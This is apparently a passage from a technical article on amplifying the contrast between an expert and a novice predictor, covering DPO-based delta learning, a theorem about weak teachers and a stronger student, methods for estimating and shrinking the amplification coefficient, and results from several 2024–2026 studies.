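Suppose the truth is 100, the expert predicts 110, the novice 130 and the student 104. With λ = 0.2, the corrected prediction is 104 + 0.2 × (110 − 130) = 100, which is exactly right even though the expert and the novice are both less accurate than the student. If the student had predicted 96, the same step would have given 92, which is further from the truth.

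If s is the student's error, the same algebra as for the expert shows that a small step reduces the mean squared error exactly when the average of s·n exceeds the average of s·e. The student's errors must therefore covary more with the novice's errors than with the expert's. If they are unrelated to both, the two averages are zero, and any step of size λ adds λ² times the mean squared contrast to the mean squared error.

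When the predictions are probabilities, the corrected prediction is p × (e / n)^λ, renormalized, where p, e and n are the probabilities that the student, expert and novice assign to an answer. A small positive λ brings the student's prediction closer to the truth exactly when log(e / n) is higher, on average, over true answers than over the answers the student would give.

### Preference training as amplification

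Preference training is the usual way to build such a correction into a language model. Each example consists of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the student's original probabilities. A coefficient β sets how strongly the training keeps the student close to those original probabilities.

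Suppose the preferred answers are random samples from the expert and the rejected ones are random samples from the novice. When a pair consists of answers a and b, the odds that a is the preferred one are the ratio e / n for a divided by the same ratio for b. The DPO loss is lowest when β times the change in the student's log-odds between a and b equals the logarithm of those odds. A student that reached this minimum would give each answer a probability proportional to

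p × (e / n)^(1/β)

This is amplification with λ = 1/β and the student in the expert's place. Training usually stops earlier, so the effective λ also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

### Delta learning

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already produces. The main student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet received preference training. The developers of Tülu 3 had trained it on answers from much larger models, which GPT-4o had graded at a cost of about $10,000.

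Geng and colleagues kept the questions but took every preferred answer from a small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one in the same family. They didn't check which answer in each pair was better. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Training data | Preferred model's score | Rejected model's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
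| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The student outperformed both of its teachers in every case. When GPT-4o relabeled the best of these datasets, it agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9, so the errors in the size-based labels did little harm.

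About a third of the total gain from the best pair came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. Without it, the average gain falls from 6.1 points to 4.4. But scores also rose on tests with checkable answers. On GSM8K's math problems, training on the Llama pair raised the student's score from 76.0% to 81.5%, even though Llama 3B itself scored 75.7%.

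In a pilot experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers from older, weaker models. DPO on the pairs raised its average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered it to 56.1.

The same model also served as its own expert. Its score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when its own answers were preferred over those of Llama 3.2 3B, and fell to 63.2 when the labels were reversed, which is good evidence that the direction of the contrast matters. The 0.4-point gain is close to the 0.6 points gained with pairs from other models, so for this student it made little difference whether the expert was a separate model.

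### The student follows whatever differs

Geng and colleagues ran a second controlled experiment in which they defined quality as the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer when asked to include some.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
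| Prefer 3 headings over another answer with 3 | 6.1 |

The equal pairs left the model almost unchanged, so preference training doesn't add headings by itself. When the pairs differed by one heading, the student went so far past the preferred answers that it put nearly every word in bold. The pairs didn't show how many headings would be enough, and the method doesn't distinguish a difference in formatting from a difference in accuracy.

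A useful contrast can also include harmful differences. Qwen 3B was more vulnerable than Qwen 1.5B to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. After training on the Qwen pair, the student's score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The researchers suspect that the contrast pointed toward less resistance. That can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet training on the Llama pair still lowered the score to 82.0. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1.

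Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well style alone predicts the label. If a feature appears in a share p of the expert's answers and a share q of the novice's, guessing the preferred answer from that feature is right with probability

½ + ½|p − q|

If the expert uses bullet points in 80% of answers and the novice in 30%, then choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither has them, picks the expert's answer 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because it contains the same difference. In pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the preferred answer was the longer one 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and ranked by a judge. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated the preferred answers to math problems from the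 rejected ones.

When they trained a small OLMo 2 model, the judged dataset raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single model pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. In contrast, Geng and colleagues found that data from one Qwen pair worked as well as the judged data for a larger OLMo 2 model. Answer length may explain part of the difference. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the preferred answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the student couldn't lower its loss just by writing more. But the students and training settings also differed, and neither group tested this explanation.

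Three of four students did better when the answers came from nine models of varying quality than when they came from single pairs, still without a judge, though the results stayed well below those with judged data. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, used both pairs labeled by model size and pairs ranked by a judge. According to Curci and colleagues, they found that the two kinds of pairs complement each other.

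*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a student improved at math problems even when trained to prefer wrong answers over right ones, which suggests that it wasn't mainly learning which answers are right. The student was an 8-billion-parameter model that originally scored about 71.1%. All the answers came from one 4-billion-parameter model, and the researchers chose the pairs by whether the final answers were correct. Preferring right answers over wrong ones worked best, raising the score to 73.0%, but pairs in which both answers were wrong still raised it to 71.9%.

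The researchers conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That is plausible for pairs with two wrong answers, where one solution may be better argued. It is less plausible for the reversed pairs, where some of the gain may come from preference training itself. A higher score after such training doesn't establish that the contrast pointed toward the right answers.

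### A theorem about teachers weaker than the student

Geng and colleagues also proved that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in a simple setting with yes-or-no questions. Each question is a list of d random numbers, and the right answer is "yes" if a weighted sum of those numbers is positive. The teachers and the student each use their own weights instead of the true ones. Each set of weights can be treated as an arrow in d-dimensional space, and only the arrow's direction affects accuracy. The share of questions a model gets wrong is the angle between its arrow and the true arrow divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 36 degrees means 80% accuracy.

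The student trains on pairs of answers, with the expert's marked as preferred and the novice's as rejected. Questions on which they agree have no effect. On the others, training moves the student's weights toward the expert's answer. Averaged over all questions, this movement is proportional to E − N, with E and N each scaled to length 1. The student therefore moves along the line S + λ(E − N), and λ grows with the number of training steps.

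Let c_E, c_N and c_S be the cosines of the three sources' angles to the truth, so that a higher cosine means higher accuracy. Scale the student's arrow to length 1 as well, and let e, n and s be the parts of the three arrows at right angles to the true one, which are their errors. Condition C1 of the theorem is

(c_E − c_N)(1 − c_S²) > c_S × s·(e − n)

The left side is the skill gap between the teachers multiplied by the student's room for improvement. The right side is positive when the error in the contrast points the same way as the student's error, in which case training would enlarge the student's error. If C1 holds and d is large enough, training for a suitable time makes the student more accurate with high probability, even if it was already better than both teachers. Training for too long can undo the gain.

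C1 is easy to satisfy in high dimensions because random directions are nearly at right angles there. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.7 in two dimensions but only 0.02 in 2,000. In Geng and colleagues' example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with those accuracies satisfy C1.

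Unlike randomly drawn teachers, real language models often choose the same wrong answers, so a student's errors may be related to its teachers' errors no matter how many parameters the models have. This hurts when the student shares the expert's errors, but it helps when the student shares the novice's, because training moves the student away from the novice's errors.

### Putting the expert in the student's place

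The theorem allows any student, so it also covers an expert that learns from its own contrast with the novice. Geng and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from C1 in a few lines. Set c_S = c_E and s = e. The squared length of e is 1 − c_E², so the condition becomes

(c_E − c_N)(1 − c_E²) > c_E(1 − c_E²) − c_E × e·n

and simplifies to

c_E × e·n > c_N(1 − c_E²)

Write ρ for the correlation between the errors, meaning the cosine of the angle between e and n. If both sources are better than chance, the condition is

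ρ > tan(expert's angle) / tan(novice's angle)

If the cosines are 0.9 and 0.7, corresponding to accuracies of about 86% and 75%, the correlation between the errors must exceed 0.47. Once the arrows are rescaled to have equal components along the truth, this is the familiar requirement that the error slope exceed 1.

If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and even a small step past the expert makes it less accurate. At λ = 1, its accuracy drops from 86% to 75%. The same teachers could still improve a third model whose errors are unrelated to theirs, because the right side of C1 is then zero and the skill gap is enough to make a small step helpful.

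A student with unrelated errors gains here, although it gained nothing in the result for numbers, because only an arrow's direction affects accuracy. The expert's arrow has a larger component along the truth than the novice's, so adding E − N lengthens the student's correct component without changing the size of its own error. This also adds the teachers' errors, but they have little effect while λ is small.

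The resulting gain can be very small. When the student's errors are unrelated to both teachers', the best point on the line satisfies

1/tan²(new angle) = 1/tan²(student's angle) + (c_E − c_N)² / W

where W is the squared length of e − n. For the student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, this gives:

| Correlation between the teachers' errors | Student's best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% |
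| 0.9 | 81.6% |
| 1 | 87.4% |

Moving the student toward the expert by the best amount, without using the novice, would give 81.8% in every row. The contrast does better only when the correlation between the teachers' errors is above about 0.92. So even for a third model, the scaled-error assumption affects the possible gain. An ideal pair of teachers would make nearly the same errors as each other but different errors from the student.

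Another way to reduce W is to average the contrasts of several pairs. If their errors are unrelated, averaging four equally good pairs divides W by four, which would raise the gain in the first row from 0.2 points to about 0.7. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did something similar with language models in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. They trained Qwen3 8B separately on pairs from several model families, then merged the resulting changes to its weights. Merging the changes from three pairs improved its average on reasoning tests by 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single pair. On search tasks, merging four gave a gain of 7.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the best single pair. Training on all the pairs together did worse than training on the best single pair. These results fit the idea that unrelated errors cancel, although Sun and colleagues attribute them to complementary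 skills learned from different pairs.

### How large the gap should be

According to the theorem, a wide skill gap between the teachers should help, and the experiments mostly support this. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each of the 21 pairs that can be formed from seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the Qwen models' answers from 1 to 5. The student's score rose as the gap between the two teachers' grades grew to about 0.55, then leveled off.

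Two pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse than before training. In both cases, the student's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers both fell. The researchers suggest that even the rejected answers were much better than the student's own, so the training taught it to avoid good answers. If so, a pair can fail because its models are too strong for the student, as well as because they are too similar to each other.

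In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the rejected answers always came from a 3-billion-parameter model, while the preferred ones came from models with up to 49 billion parameters. Taking the preferred answers from a stronger model hardly changed the student's math scores but improved its science and programming scores, even though all the training problems were in math.

A small contrast can have a large effect. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2024) used a small model after preference training as the expert and the same model before that training as the novice. They trained a larger model toward p × (e / n)^(1/γ), so λ is 1/γ, and values of γ below 1 worked best. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares answers to difficult requests, preference training had raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score only from 2.4 to 4.0. Transferring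 that change to a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 39.7 to 49.6. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model as the source, the larger model scored 45.0.

The choice of models to contrast also matters. When Zhu and colleagues trained a larger untuned model using the contrast between a small model before and after tuning, the larger model improved only from 7.7 to 9.3. They concluded that it first needed good instruction data of its own.

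*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) describes training a student model on answers produced by amplifying the contrast between an expert and a novice. The expert was a 3-billion-parameter model after preference training, and the novice was the same model before that training. Imitating the amplified answers raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average on two tests judged by a language model from 35.2 to 48.0, while imitating the expert's ordinary answers raised it only to 35.9. A further round of preference training, with the amplified answers preferred over the student's own, raised the average to 52.7. Results were best with λ between about 1 and 2.3, and they were better when the small model was closer in size to the student.

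The same experiments included a version of Zhu and colleagues' method that measured the contrast on answers written by the small model instead of on an outside dataset. The student's average then fell from 35.2 to 25.6, so a contrast that helps on one set of answers can hurt on another.

Most of these gains are in how highly a judge rates the answers. The student that rose to 52.7 scored 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 80.4% before training, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU also fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues' student stayed within half a point of its original scores on both tests, but it improved from 41% to 47% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

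## Estimating the conditions and choosing how far to amplify

Deciding whether to amplify the difference between a particular expert and novice requires questions with trusted answers. Neither source should have seen these questions before, because a model that memorized the answers during training would look more accurate than it is on new questions.

### Comparing the expert with the novice

The expert has to be more accurate than the novice on these questions. For numerical predictions, the error slope b can exceed 1 only if the novice's mean squared error is larger than the expert's. For probabilities, the expert's lead has to be positive. A pair that fails this condition needs no further testing.

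If one student supplies both predictions through labeler tags, every formula uses the student's own predictions, so its accuracy under each tag should be close to that of the labelers the tag represents. Suppose the expert labelers are right on 80% of the questions and the novice labelers on 60%. A student that scores 79% under the expert tag and 61% under the novice tag has learned the difference. If it scores 79% and 76% instead, it has mostly failed to learn it, and the remaining contrast between its predictions may be little more than a difference in wording.

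Telling a model to answer as an expert or a novice is a poor substitute for training it on labels from experts or novices. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six language models reading questions that Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had answered. They told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils got 69% right and the models between 95.6% and 98.5%. More capable models from the same company were even further from the pupils.

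Prompting a model to answer as an expert doesn't reliably produce expert answers either. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that a short description of an expert lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. But when a language model graded open-ended answers, long descriptions raised the grades in five of eight categories.

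*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reported better results with nine open models on 27 tasks. Expert prompts helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the wording. But the effects were small. Each step up in the education level described in the prompt added about 0.7 percentage points, so the five steps from "uneducated" to graduate level would add about 3.5. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, lowered performance by almost 30 points in the worst case. The difference between a model's predictions under two prompts may therefore have little to do with knowledge.

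### Estimating the slope and its uncertainty

When the predictions are numbers, each question contributes e(n − e), where e is the expert's error and n is the novice's, and the average is positive exactly when b exceeds 1. When they are probabilities, each question contributes the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability for the right answer to the novice's, minus KL(E, N). In both cases, a positive average means that a small step past the expert helps.

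A bootstrap interval shows how much the estimated slope depends on which questions happened to be in the set. Each of several thousand repetitions draws as many questions as the set contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and recomputes the slope. The middle 95% of these slopes form the interval. Questions about the same passage or patient should enter a sample together, because they aren't independent evidence.

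The closer the slope is to 1, the more questions it takes to detect the difference. If the novice's typical error is twice the expert's and the errors are roughly normal, it takes about 50 questions to distinguish a slope of 1.4 from 1, and about 250 for a slope of 1.2. Detecting a slope of 1.2 is hardly worth the effort, since even the best λ would reduce the squared error by only 1.5%, compared with 7% for a slope of 1.4.

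Random mistakes in the answer key that are unrelated to either source's errors add the same amount to the averages of e² and e·n. This pulls the measured slope toward 1 without moving it past 1. Mistakes that the key shares with the expert are more serious, because they hide the errors that amplification should correct.

### Repeating the test by subject and difficulty

The slope for a whole set is the average of its parts' slopes, weighted by each part's share of the expert's squared error. If physics questions account for three quarters of that error and have a slope of 1.6, and history questions account for the rest and have a slope of 0.6, the overall slope is 1.35. The set passes, but amplification would make the history answers worse, as it did for the bad 20% of questions in the earlier mixture.

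Such differences occurred in the tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, where expert prompts helped or did no harm in history for every model, but did harm or failed to help in physics and engineering.

The user should choose the groups before looking at the results. With twenty groups and a 95% interval for each, about one interval will miss the true slope by chance. Difficulty ratings should come from a source other than the expert and novice, such as an exam's grade level or other people's scores. Sorting questions by how badly the novice missed them would inflate the slope among the "hard" ones, because it selects questions where the unrelated part of the novice's error happened to add to the part it shares with the expert.

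### Choosing λ and shrinking it

The user should choose λ on one half of the trusted questions and confirm it on the other half. For numerical predictions, the best λ is the average of e(n − e) divided by the mean squared contrast. For probabilities, the user can try a range of values and keep the one with the lowest average log loss. That loss is convex in λ, so a curve with two dips means there is a mistake in the calculation.

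The estimate then needs shrinking toward 0. Write λ* for the true best value, λ̂ for the estimate and σ for its standard error, which is the spread of λ̂ across bootstrap samples. If the estimate is right on average, multiplying it by a factor s leaves an average squared error above the minimum by

D × ((1 − s)²λ*² + s²σ²)

where D is the mean squared contrast. This is lowest at s = λ*² / (λ*² + σ²). Since λ̂² is λ*² + σ² on average, we can estimate the factor by

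s = 1 − σ²/λ̂²

An estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2 becomes 0.3. If the standard error is as large as the estimate, the factor is zero and the expert's prediction is left unchanged. A cautious user would also set λ to 0 whenever the interval for b includes 1, because the data then don't show which direction is right.

### Leaving out answers that the expert finds very unlikely

When the predictions are probabilities, a large λ also calls for the usual filter, which drops any answer whose probability under the expert is less than some fraction, often a tenth, of that of the expert's top answer.

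In the earlier case, the expert assigns three answers probabilities of (0.70, 0.29, 0.01), the novice assigns them (0.60, 0.399, 0.001), and the first answer is true. With λ = 2 and no filter, the true answer's probability fell to 0.45 and the third answer's rose to 0.47. The filter removes the third answer from the calculation. If that answer keeps the expert's probability of 0.01 and the other two share the remaining 0.99, amplification gives (0.85, 0.14, 0.01).

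Most text generators instead set the probabilities of excluded answers to zero. That is fine for picking the next word, but it is risky when the probabilities themselves are the output, because giving a single true answer probability zero makes the average log loss infinite.

The filter fixes errors that come from the ratio of two tiny probabilities. It doesn't remove a wrong answer to which the expert assigns a high probability, correct a mistake that both sources make equally, or restore a true answer that falls below the threshold.

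The best threshold also varies. *MACD* (2026) searched on three video benchmarks and found that the best fraction was 0.5 on two and 0.0036, almost no filter, on the third. At any threshold, the user should also score the filter alone, with λ = 0, because Bendre and colleagues traced most of an apparent gain from contrast to the filter.

### An example with invented data

Suppose an experienced surveyor and a trainee estimate the heights of ten buildings by eye, in meters. All the figures are invented.

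| Building | True height | Expert | Novice | e | n | e(n − e) | (e − n)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 26 | 28 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 31 | 28 | 29 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 | 14 | 2 | −4 | −12 | 36 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | 49 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 27 | 25 | 20 | −2 | −7 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 35 | 38 | 34 | 3 | −1 | −12 | 16 |
| 7 | 24 | 20 | 25 | −4 | 1 | −20 | 25 |
| 8 | 16 | 15 | 24 | −1 | 8 | −9 | 81 |
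| 9 | 44 | 39 | 38 | −5 | −6 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | 115 | 10 | 25 | 150 | 225 |
| Average | | | | | | 13.7 | 43.0 |

The expert's mean squared error is 20.9 and the novice's is 91.3, so the expert is clearly better. The average of e·n is 34.6, so b is 34.6/20.9 = 1.66. The best λ is 13.7/43.0 = 0.32, which lowers the expert's mean squared error by 21%, to 16.5. Amplification stops reducing the error at twice that value, λ = 0.64, and λ = 1 would raise the error to 36.5.

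These estimates depend almost entirely on building 10, a 90-meter tower. The column e(n − e) adds up to 137, but the tower contributes 150, so the other nine buildings sum to about −13. Without the tower, b is 0.88 and the best λ is −0.06. On the other nine buildings, λ = 0.32 raises the squared error from 12.1 to 15.3.

The bootstrap interval for b is wide, running from roughly 0.4 to 2.2, and about 35% of the samples leave the tower out. Splitting the data is less reliable with so few questions. Buildings 1 to 5 give λ = 0.28, which lowers the error on buildings 6 to 10 by 24%, but only because the tower is among them. The odd-numbered buildings give λ = −0.10.

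The user therefore sets λ = 0 for now, and should first check that the tower's figures aren't a typing error. If they are genuine, both people may overestimate tall buildings, the trainee more so, which is the pattern amplification requires. Testing another few dozen tall buildings would show whether this is so, and λ could stay at 0 for low buildings.

### How people have chosen λ in practice

Few published coefficients come from a procedure like this one. Most come from trying several values and keeping the one with the best score.

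In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced ExPO, which amplifies the change that preference training makes to a language model's weights. For each of twelve published models, they tried values of λ up to 0.5 and kept the one that produced the answers rated highest on average by a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For seven of the models, this was 0.5, the largest value tried, so their best values may have been higher.

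They also trained one model on different shares of the same preference data:

| Share of data | Best λ | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 3.13 | 4.79 |
| 10% | 8 | 3.59 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4.37 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.30 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 5.66 | 5.81 |

Less training presumably moves the weights a shorter distance, so reaching the same place takes a larger multiple of the difference. A λ that worked for one pair is therefore a poor guide to the right λ for the next, even when the starting model and data source are the same.

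Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, tested a similar contrast in image generators. Their method, AlignGraft, computes how training on a reward changes a small generator's predictions, multiplies that difference by a coefficient, and adds it to the predictions of a larger generator without that training. They varied the coefficient from 0.5 to 8. Scores for human preference and correct composition rose to a broad peak between about 2 and 4 and then fell, while the score for legible text rose and leveled off. With a coefficient of 2, the large generator's score for placing the right objects in the right positions and colors rose from 0.68 to 0.90, just below the small trained model's 0.93.

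Language models show the same rise and fall when scored by accuracy. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolates a model's weights from those at the start of training and at step 300. Accuracy on competition math problems peaked at the weights projected for about step 900 (λ = 2), then declined. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of coding models, the usable range of coefficients was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a 32-billion-parameter one.

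The best contrast strength varies by task. In *MACD*'s search, the best values on the three benchmarks were 1.0, 1.5 and 2.6, though nearby values did about as well. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) reports good results for one model with a strength of 0.25 on one set of questions and 0.75 on another. No fixed value did well everywhere, but a rule that adjusted the strength automatically was competitive throughout.

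A filter may reduce the decline at high λ. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* tested λ up to infinity, where words are ranked by the ratio alone, with a filter in place. Ratings from a reward model stayed fairly high even at infinite λ, and answers written with λ of 1 or more generally beat those written with smaller values.

In *DoubtLess*, Luo and Chen (2026) used a sounder selection procedure, choosing one strength on a 2026 math contest and then applying it unchanged to seven other benchmarks. They computed intervals by bootstrapping over problems. They contrasted a small model told to be brief with the same model told to double-check everything, so the contrast concerned length rather than expertise. Applying it to a larger model shortened that model's reasoning by 31% and reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points.

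### Tuning against a score that isn't truth

If a judge favors confident phrasing, technical vocabulary and length, tuning λ on that judge's score selects for these signs of expertise whether or not the answers are right.

In the ExPO results, for example, the chosen λ raised one Llama 3 model's win rate in a judged comparison from 36.0% to 37.8% but lowered its score on GSM8K's math problems from 67.3% to 59.6%. Another model's GSM8K score doubled, from 14.0% to 28.3%, so the judged score didn't indicate whether correctness would improve or worsen. Zheng and colleagues also found that the model trained on 40% of the data wrote much longer answers even at a very small λ. The preferred answers in its training data were longer than the rejected ones, and amplification exaggerated that difference.

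Xie and colleagues describe the same problem in image generation. At high strengths, the contrast from a small generator trained for human preference gave the large, untrained generator's pictures oversaturated colors. The contrast from one trained for composition left the objects on a plain white background. They suggest that each scorer gives high scores to a different shortcut. Most of the scores they measured eventually fell, so a sweep over strengths would have caught the worst pictures, but a score can keep rising for some time after the pictures have begun to get worse.

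### Questions harder than those tested

A slope measured on one set of questions applies to similar questions. People usually want amplification for harder questions, where trusted answers are scarce and the expert is more often wrong. Amplifying on those questions requires also assuming that the slope stays above 1 as difficulty rises.

The slopes in successive difficulty bands give some evidence about whether amplifying will still help on harder questions. If the slopes are 1.9, 1.6 and 1.3 from easy to hard, extending the straight line gives 1.0 in the next band, where amplifying gains nothing, and less than 1 in later bands. Slopes of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.5 would modestly support going one band further, if the interval in the hardest band lies above 1. But the two patterns can be hard to tell apart with only three bands and wide intervals. The test that withholds the best source can also be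 used on harder questions, but it would miss an error that all the sources share.

The slope will also probably fall eventually as questions get harder. It equals the correlation between the two sources' errors times the ratio of the novice's typical error to the expert's, so it can't exceed that ratio. On questions so hard that the expert does no better than the novice, the ratio is 1 and amplification can't help, however similar their errors are. The ratio is also easier to estimate than the slope, which makes it worth tracking across the bands. If it is close to 1 in the hardest band with trusted answers, λ should be 0 for anything harder.
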